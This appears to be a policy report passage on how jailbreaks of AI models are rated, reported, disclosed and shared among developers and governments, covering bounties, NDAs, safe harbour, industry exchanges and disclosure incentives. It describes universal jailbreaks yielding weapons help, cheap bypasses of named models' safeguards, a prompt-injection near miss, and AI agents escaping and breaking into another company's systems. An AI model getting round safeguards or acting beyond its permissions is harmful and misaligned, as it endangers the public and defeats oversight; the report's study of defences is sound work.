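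None of Anthropic's four measures directly covers whether attackers are using a jailbreak either, although its description of the most severe cases mentions active attacks. A developer is well placed to add this information because it can search its own records for the technique, as Anthropic did after Pliny's claim, whereas the maker of ordinary software often cannot see who is attacking its customers. A moderate jailbreak that appears in hundreds of real conversations may need a faster response than a severe one that only a trusted tester has used.

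### Use of the scale since July

Anthropic invited researchers, companies and governments to criticise the draft, and opened a programme for outsiders to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is also the name of the top CJS level, so the statement would not rule out jailbreaks rated high or medium. Readers would learn more if Anthropic published the number found at each level.

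On September 1, shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common jailbreak rating system. It did not name the partners or say whether the system would build on Anthropic's draft, which had come out two months earlier. OpenAI's support would matter because a government could not compare different companies' jailbreaks using a scale that only Anthropic applied to its own models.

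Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. A common score would make those reports easier to compare, but it would not bind the officials who receive them. The Commerce Department could still send an is-informed letter over a jailbreak that every company rated CJS-0.

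## How can an outside researcher report a jailbreak?

Amazon could report its Fable 5 jailbreak directly to Anthropic. Most people who find a jailbreak have no contacts at the developer, so they depend on whatever reporting channels it offers. Some large developers offer hardly any.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software security has an established procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps quiet for a limited time, known as an embargo. The maker releases a patch. Then one of them publishes the details, so that users know to install the patch and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. Without a time limit, a company could leave a flaw unrepaired for years while the researcher stayed silent. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to publish details after 30 days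 for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

Many companies publish rules for people who want to test their products. A company that also pays for valid reports runs a bug bounty. If a flaw affects several companies, a neutral coordinator can contact all of them, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988.

In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre examined in *From bugs to bypasses* whether public programmes for reporting software vulnerabilities could be adapted for AI safeguards. They hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage researchers to report jailbreaks responsibly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define clearly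 what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce.

The two agencies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe reported in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer needs mature security processes first, or it may mishandle the jailbreaks people send in. The agencies left open how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models and how public the programmes should be.

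### Why jailbreaks are harder to fix and publish

A jailbreak exploits what a model has learned from a vast number of examples, so a developer may not be able to fix it by correcting a few lines of code, as programmers often can with a software flaw. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), OpenAI has argued that such problems don't suit bug bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Google has said that completely preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

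Gleave and his co-author, the jailbreak researcher Rich Barton-Cooper, reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experiment with retrained classifiers supports this claim. But a reworded version of a jailbreak may still work, so it is hard to tell when the jailbreak is fixed and an embargo should end.

The same jailbreak prompt may work once and fail the next time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports about a model's answers include how often the bad answer appears. A developer can then tell a reliable technique from one that worked by chance.

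Publishing the details of a jailbreak is riskier than publishing those of an ordinary software flaw, because users of a hosted model can't protect themselves by installing a patch. The details may help researchers and other developers, but they also help anyone who wants to attack a model that still has the weakness. If one company has blocked the technique and five others haven't, publication puts those five at risk.

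Another reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks from its security programme is that they affect only the user's own session. Security teams mostly worry about flaws that let an outsider steal a customer's data or take over an account, and a jailbreak usually does neither. This is a sensible way to divide work between teams, but it doesn't justify lacking a good reporting route, because a jailbreak confined to one session can still help someone make a biological weapon.

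### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 companies that make AI products, up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Eleven companies' policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those treated jailbreak reports as valid.

Anthropic and OpenAI now run the main programmes for reporting jailbreaks, and both pay for universal jailbreaks that extract help with biological threats. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for cyber jailbreaks of that model. The table also lists a web form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

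| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Reward | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Needs Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks | None | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
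| Anthropic's web form | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks in biology | None stated | None stated |

Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' terms concentrate on biology. A researcher who finds a jailbreak for chemical or nuclear weapons has less guidance on how to report it. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty excludes jailbreaks and other safety problems, but its rules give an email address for reporting them.

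OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. It covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of company secrets, and ways to evade account bans. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and that it can fix with a specific change.

Rewards for reporting jailbreaks have increased. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty offered up to $15,000 in 2024 (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024). In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into a continuing programme.

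Looking for jailbreaks may pay poorly. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifier design and found one serious jailbreak, which wasn't universal. If they had shared a $35,000 reward, they would have earned about $20 an hour. Researchers are less likely to be paid if the company rewards only the first person to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its full reward only for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions.

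According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. The Fable 5 programme is unpaid, so it does little to reduce that incentive.

### Developers with no proper route

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried Google's alternatives and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal complaint, but can't describe the method used to get the answer or find out whether anyone has acted on the report.

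SpaceXAI tells researchers to email its safety team. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the team a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper also write that anyone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer. This overstates the problem in Anthropic's case, since it has both the web form and the email address. But a reporting channel is only useful if the right person reads the report, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper have had to approach people they knew inside companies to get attention for their findings.

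Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its ordinary security programme within three business days, but that programme excludes jailbreaks, so the promise may not cover them. In June Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. OpenAI's announcements of its two programmes give no deadline for a reply.

### Silence after the fix

Researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join either biology bounty. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants say they are taking part, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

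Some secrecy is reasonable. The test questions show what a developer considers most dangerous, and details of the classifiers could help an attacker get past them. An old jailbreak may also work again with small changes. But none of this requires a researcher to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the company took to fix it.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Some skilled testers seem to agree. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the work was in their area of interest but an NDA was a lot to ask.

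The agreements may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic says its ordinary bug bounty will never restrict researchers from reporting to other organisations, and it gives Fable 5 testers the same freedom. The biology bounty, however, forbids sharing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Biological risks may justify more caution about what the public learns, but a developer whose model has the same weakness needs to know about it.

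### Two jailbreaks that affected most of the industry

In a 2025 case, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to CERT/CC, a neutral coordinator. One jailbreak worked on services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the other worked on seven of the eight.

CERT/CC notified five companies of two jailbreaks on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X, which then ran the chatbot Grok, on April 8. It published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) on April 25. The first five companies therefore had 50 days to respond, but X had only 17. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that a weakness shared by so many services made an attack more likely.

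The researchers didn't have to find the right contact at every company, and no company could keep the report secret forever. But the public learned little about the repairs. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, without naming them. It published a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC listed six other companies with no statement and marked their status as unknown.

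A coordinator can deliver a warning and set a publication date, but it can't force a company to answer. If the jailbreaks had been more dangerous, CERT/CC would have had a hard choice between publishing while some services might still be vulnerable and letting companies that hadn't answered delay the notice.

### One report for every affected company

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that researchers often didn't know where to send a report, and that organisations seldom passed reports on to others who needed them. Filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

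The FLARE-AI tool produces one report that can go to several recipients. The user answers six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and the tool suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts at CERT/CC can review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool in July, when it was still a demonstration and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

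Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to vet researchers, grade their jailbreaks by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish their work and pay them from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model and how long each company took to fix them.

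Such an organisation would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, so anyone who stole them could do great damage. It could reduce the danger by deleting dangerous answers once experts had graded them and by keeping unfixed jailbreaks for as short a time as possible. It would also need enough specialists to handle false and duplicate reports, a burden the British agencies warned about.

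Developers could make other changes without waiting for a clearinghouse. Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask them to accept reports all year and on more kinds of harm, publish their grading rules (Anthropic has published a draft for hacking), and let an independent expert hear appeals. The two would keep NDAs for harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Limiting NDAs in this way seems the easiest improvement to defend, because it protects the dangerous details and still lets the public learn how often safeguards fail.

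### Legal protection for testers

To test a safeguard, a researcher usually has to ask the model for something the developer's terms forbid. The developer may close the researcher's account or, in the worst case, take legal action. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to pursue people who test in good faith.

Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. But such a clause may not help someone who reports a jailbreak. Anthropic, for example, protects research that follows its bug bounty policy, which excludes jailbreaks.

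US law also leaves some AI researchers without clear protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

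In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers. A company that signs up agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action against the researcher, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. It also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. SiliconANGLE reported that the promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A researcher who tests one jailbreak on five companies' models is therefore fully covered only if all five have signed up.

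The main argument for safe harbour is that legal threats mostly discourage honest people. A criminal has already decided to break the rules, but a university researcher may drop a project if a lawyer advises against it. Developers then learn about fewer jailbreaks, and attackers can use the unreported ones for longer.

But a promise that protected anyone who claimed good intentions would be easy to abuse. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign, for example, told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic therefore protects only researchers who report promptly, avoid other people's data, do no more than they need to prove the flaw, and never demand payment in return for disclosure. These conditions mostly concern researchers' actions, which a company can check more easily than their motives.

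Universal jailbreaks make it hard to follow the rule about doing no more than necessary, because a researcher can prove that a jailbreak works across biology only by collecting several dangerous answers. It is reasonable to require advance approval for this work. Anthropic gives accepted bounty hunters a fixed set of questions and a separate, free version of the model for authorised tests, which limits what they need to extract and helps the company distinguish them from attackers.

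A company also can't exempt anyone from criminal law. If a jailbreak makes a model generate sexual images of children, keeping the images as evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and refers the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting it.

The weakest part of Anthropic's promise is that Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to judge harshly, and researchers can't know before they start work how it will judge them. Letting an independent reviewer settle disputed cases would make the promise more reliable without protecting people who ignore the conditions.

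## How do developers share threat information with one another?

Outside researchers find some of the jailbreaks that matter, and developers find others in their own tests and records. Developers also learn about the people who use jailbreaks, such as which stolen keys these people hold and how they organise an attack. Threat information means any such details that can help others defend themselves.

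A jailbreak that one company discovers may also work on its competitors' models, as both of the jailbreaks CERT/CC handled in 2025 did. A user whom one company bans can also move to another, whose safeguards may be weaker. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but defeating those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A user whom Anthropic bans therefore has cheap alternatives, unless the next company knows what to look for.

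### Sharing, reporting and response

Developers share threat information with one another mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and gets it to write a program for attacking a water company. The developer's staff close the account, block the jailbreak and warn the water company. This is incident response, which is urgent and mostly the developer's own job. A law may also require the developer to formally notify an authority, within a set number of days, that a defined event has occurred. This is incident reporting. The developer may also send the jailbreak to its competitors so that they can test their own models. This is information sharing, which is usually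 voluntary, can go from any party to any other and can happen before anyone has been harmed.

The Forum warns against designing one system to do all three jobs. If telling other companies about a jailbreak can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will share less. If reports are due before a company can finish investigating, authorities will get unreliable reports. An authority can also collect reports for years without the staff to act on them. The Forum would leave near misses and weak warning signs to voluntary sharing and reserve formal reports for events that meet a clear definition.

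These distinctions are sensible, but the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from a narrow definition of a reportable event. The Forum told a US government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced AI, especially CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Before that, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them.

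As of May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers information of three kinds:

| Kind of information | What a member might share |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | A jailbreak, or a way of corrupting a model's training data |
| Threats | Signs that identify a group trying to break into or manipulate a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a new model can help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack |

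Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, all tied to safety or security. They may use it to improve how they detect threats and monitor for misuse, strengthen their safeguards, and check their own systems for the same weakness. They may also use it in safety training, testing, research, internal policy and plans for handling incidents. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements for the exchange to protect members' trade secrets and keep members within competition law.

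The scope is deliberately narrow. According to the Forum, a vague mandate can leave people with too many reports they have no use for, while the one team that needed a warning never gets it. For example, a biosecurity engineer at Microsoft would soon stop reading a feed that also included every complaint about rude chatbots.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security weaknesses (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It also reported using the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use requests in biology and hacking. Three months later it said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gave no example.

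An outsider can't tell from these statements even roughly how many jailbreaks members have exchanged. The Forum has not published how long warnings take to arrive, how often recipients act on them, or what happens to a member that shares nothing or misuses what it receives. The jailbreaks themselves need to stay secret, but publishing a yearly count would hardly help attackers.

Membership also doesn't guarantee good safeguards. Google belongs to the Forum, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply. A member can learn about an attack but lack the staff or the will to build a classifier to stop it.

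The Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok; the French company Mistral; or the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In the 2025 case, CERT/CC had to warn both DeepSeek and X, which ran Grok at the time, so an exchange among Forum members alone would have missed at least those two companies.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to explore appropriate ways to exchange information with governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and members may be especially reluctant to include Chinese companies. For example, Anthropic attributed the 2025 spying campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and would probably not want to tell a Chinese company how it tracks that group. But the Forum could send such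 a company a jailbreak without saying who used it, and the company could then train its next model to resist the technique.

### An invented jailbreak travels from company A to company B

The Forum's public documents describe the limits of the exchange but not how it works day to day. The following example is invented except for the rules about what company B may do, which come from the agreement.

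Suppose company A's monitoring flags an account that has obtained detailed answers about a dangerous virus. An investigator finds that the user used a jailbreak nobody at A has seen before. A's red team tries it 50 times, and it works 40 times. The team records the technique, the models it works on, its success rate, the safeguards that missed it and the date of its first known use. The team also rates the jailbreak's severity. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a common system for rating severity based on capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

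A then decides what to leave out. It deletes the answers about the virus, because B needs to know that the jailbreak works but not how to grow the virus. It removes the user's name and unrelated conversations. It also leaves out the details of its own classifiers, which are a trade secret and would help an attacker if they leaked. If A suspects an organised group, it may keep some technical traces, such as network addresses, so that B can recognise the same people.

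On Wednesday, A sends the report through the Forum's confidential channel to the safety teams at B and the other members. B's testers try the jailbreak on Thursday, and it works 15 times out of 50. They are now allowed to write variations of it to train B's refusals and classifiers, add it to B's regular tests, and search B's records for earlier uses. They find an account that used the same jailbreak two weeks before, and its owner may well be the person A has just banned. B is not allowed to use the report to improve its model's biology skills or to tell customers that A's product is unsafe, because neither is among the nine permitted uses.

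B deploys a retrained classifier the following Tuesday, eight days after A's discovery. Any of the steps could have taken longer or failed.

| Step | Day | What could delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A confirms the jailbreak | 0–1 | Staff treat the case as a one-off and only ban the account |
| A sends the report | 2 | Lawyers object, or A chooses not to share |
| B tests the jailbreak | 3 | Nobody at B is responsible for such reports, or A removed too much for B to repeat the attack |
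| B deploys a fix | 8 | The new classifier blocks too many harmless questions, or B considers the risk too small |

A's hardest decision is whether to repair its own model before sharing the report. If it shares the report first, every reader learns of an attack that still works on A's model. If A had waited for its own repair on day 10, and B had then needed the same six days, B's model would have stayed vulnerable until day 16, twice as long. A could reduce the risk to itself by first sending the report only to companies whose models are vulnerable, but it would have to test their models to find out which ones are.

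### Legal obstacles to sharing

Competition law limits what rivals can discuss. When AI companies compare the dangerous abilities of unreleased models, they could end up discussing release dates or prices. A shared list of banned users could look like a joint boycott if every member automatically refused to serve anyone on it.

Such a list would also be unfair to people whom one company had flagged by mistake. In the earlier classifier example, only about one in 54 blocked conversations was harmful. Sharing raw flags would spread thousands of errors across the industry. Companies and their users are safer if each recipient treats a warning as a reason to check its own evidence and then makes its own decision.

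Sharing information can serve commercial interests as well as safety. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that OpenAI had confirmed exchanging information through the Forum about the unauthorised copying of models by distillation. Sharing this information may improve safety because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But copying also costs American companies a great deal of money, and a competition regulator has more reason to look closely when rivals cooperate to protect their profits.

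Privacy law matters because threat information often comes from private conversations. The activist who attacked European political parties through Claude mixed their own requests with those of customers whose keys had been stolen. If Anthropic had passed on the complete records, it would also have exposed those customers' work.

Sharing threat information can create legal risk for both the sender and the recipient. If a developer tells another that its classifier missed an attack for three weeks, that message could become evidence in a lawsuit. Once the recipient has read it, they can no longer claim that they didn't know about the weakness. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against sending or opening such a report.

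In the United States, Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to ease such fears about sharing information on cyber threats. The law protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack, share or apply defensive measures, or monitor networks, and protects cooperation from antitrust claims, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It also exempts shared information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

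The law's coverage of jailbreaks is less clear. A stolen login key or a jailbreak that helps someone break into networks seems close to the law's purpose. A prompt that gets a chatbot to give advice on a pathogen is harder to describe as a cyber threat, although it may be more dangerous.

Congress has also made the law hard to rely on. It let the protections lapse on September 30, 2025, then restored them six weeks later until January 30, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. On February 3 the president signed another renewal, lasting only until September 30, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals and lapses made long-term planning difficult. Wiley Rein reported in early September that a long-term renewal had widespread support. Anything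 a company shares after September 30 is protected only if the law is extended again, so its lawyers need to check whether that has happened before it sends a report.

Inside Privacy noted in 2025 that companies could still legally exchange threat information during a lapse in the law, but could no longer rely on its protections. Those protections still cover whatever a company properly shared while the law was in force. Wiley Rein suggests contracts as a possible fallback. A contract can bar the companies that sign it from revealing one another's secrets, but it can't stop an injured outsider from suing them or exempt them from competition law.

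### Channels to the US government

Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and when Amazon jailbroke Fable 5, it promptly told Anthropic. The dispute began when the finding reached officials, who had no agreed way to judge it. In the settlement at the end of June, Anthropic committed to exchanging information with the government more regularly.

Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and to notify the relevant officials. It would also show them its reports on attackers before publication. For models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, Anthropic would give selected agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers. Officials who had already tested a safeguard could better judge a claim that someone had broken it.

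These are voluntary promises by one company. Anthropic did not set a deadline for notifying officials or define a "significant" jailbreak. The two sides had disagreed in June over whether Amazon's finding counted as one.

Anthropic also agreed to join a clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form it in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches, but does not mention jailbreaks.

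If a jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in a web browser, the developer should report the flaw to the clearinghouse, which can help get the browser repaired. It should also report the jailbreak to other AI developers and to the officials whom Anthropic has promised to notify.

The clearinghouse opened in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws, but named no participating companies and gave no numbers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them.

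By September, Gold Eagle's work was somewhat clearer. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency manage it together. It checks reports of flaws found with AI and merges duplicates, so that a software maker gets one confirmed report instead of 20 versions. It then notifies the maker through a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that the cybersecurity agency already used for flaws found by people. Experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*.

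In October Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups on AI's security risks. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that the cybersecurity agency that helps run Gold Eagle had no visible part in it. A developer with an urgent warning could lose hours working out which office should receive it. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for a fusion center for AI threats, which could give developers one obvious place to call.

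### The proposed SAFE exchange

On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed an exchange that would include the thousands of businesses that use AI agents without building models. Neither the Forum nor Gold Eagle was designed for these businesses. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that participants in the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would confidentially report security incidents and near misses. The exchange would notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish advice. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could use directly.

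If an agent at a bank follows instructions hidden in an email and tries to copy customer files, but a permission setting stops it, the bank today would probably fix its set-up and tell nobody. Under the proposed SAFE initiative, it could report the near miss, and another bank with the same agent could check its own permissions before the trick worked there. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes them now. Krell also says that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no software flaw to patch, so existing systems for reporting flaws don't suit such cases well.

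The draft is less clear about how much participants would have to do. The Linux Foundation emphasises learning over blame or enforcement, but participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive also reported deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. These duties make SAFE partly a reporting system, though reports would go to a private body instead of a public authority. Joining would still be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

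Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to the first draft. None of the five was listed as a Forum member in May. SAFE would benefit greatly if OpenAI and Anthropic joined, since both companies' models attacked real targets during tests this year. The draft calls for independent governance so that no single company controls the findings. Techzine reported that Nvidia has since stepped back from leading the alliance, which is now hosted by the Linux Foundation.

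### The comparison with aviation

The Linux Foundation modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others voluntarily and confidentially report hazards and mistakes. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people who report a mistake are not reporting it to the agency that could punish them. The Frontier Model Forum is also separate from any regulator, but companies run it themselves, and it has no outside body like NASA to analyse the reports and publish the lessons.

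AI developers have to restrict the most useful details about a jailbreak to a small group, because an attacker who reads a warning can use the jailbreak or change it. This makes sharing harder than in aviation, where NASA can tell everyone about a confusing runway sign because the sign stays the same after the warning. AI companies outside the group therefore get less protection than a small airline gets from NASA.

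The Linux Foundation doesn't say how many accidents NASA's reporting system has prevented. That number would be hard to produce because better aircraft, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer, so nobody can credit a fall in crashes to the reports alone. The number of reports would show how willing people are to speak up, but not how many lives the reports saved.

AI developers could more directly measure the immediate effect of sharing. A company that receives a jailbreak can test it the same day and record whether it works and when a fix takes effect. In the invented example, the jailbreak worked on B's model in 30% of attempts, and B fixed the weakness six days after receiving the report. If the Forum published the share of reported jailbreaks that worked on another member's models, and how long fixes typically took, outsiders could judge whether the exchange was closing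 weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed open.

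## What makes a company disclose misuse, and what makes it keep quiet?

Most channels for sharing information between developers are voluntary, so companies choose what to reveal. Most of the harm from disclosing misuse falls on the developer that discloses it. Customers may lose confidence, victims may sue, regulators may investigate, and other attackers may copy the method before anyone blocks it. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks after officials heard about one jailbreak, and other companies may consider this when they decide what to report.

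Much of the benefit of disclosing misuse goes to others. Competitors can block the same jailbreak, and possible victims can check their systems. The developer earns some credit for openness, and its threat reports promote its monitoring. But a case that the monitoring missed makes it look weak, so the company has more reason to keep that case quiet.

### A payoff table for two companies

Suppose companies A and B have each discovered a different jailbreak that works on both companies' models. A company that warns the other loses $3 million, with $2 million coming from the effects of publicity, including lost customers and copycat attacks, and $1 million from lawsuits and investigations. The warning saves the company that receives it $5 million. These figures are invented.

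| Gain or loss in $ million | B tells A | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **A tells B** | A +2, B +2 | A −3, B +5 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A +5, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A is $3 million better off keeping quiet, and the same is true for B. If both follow their own interests, both keep quiet and gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 million if both had disclosed. The attackers also harm the public, and the table does not include that harm.

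A government or an industry body can change the result by making disclosure cheaper or silence more expensive. On money alone, a company will disclose when

cost of disclosing < chance of being found out × cost of being found out

Suppose confidentiality removes the $2 million publicity cost and legal protection removes the $1 million legal cost. Suppose also that a company that hides a jailbreak has a 20% chance of being caught and paying a $10 million penalty. Silence then costs $2 million on average.

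| Rule | Cost of disclosing ($ million) | Average cost of silence ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | Silence |
| Confidentiality | 1 | 0 | Silence |
| Legal protection | 2 | 0 | Silence |
| Confidentiality and legal protection | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Penalty for silence | 3 | 2 | Silence |
| Penalty and confidentiality | 1 | 2 | Disclosure |

In this example, the penalty is too small to make a company disclose misuse unless confidentiality makes disclosure less damaging to the company. A much larger penalty, or a better chance of catching companies that keep quiet, would be enough without confidentiality.

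Real companies also deal with one another repeatedly. If B stops warning a company that never sends warnings, A loses $5 million by staying quiet each time B finds something. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust. Reciprocity should encourage disclosure in a group of six, but a member that shares nothing can claim it found nothing.

A company may also be reluctant to disclose first, because the first to disclose attracts more attention than the third. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*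 (Constantin, 2026). Their timing may reflect this reluctance, or they may have searched their records only after hearing about OpenAI's case. No malicious user was involved in these incidents, but the same incentives apply to misuse.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

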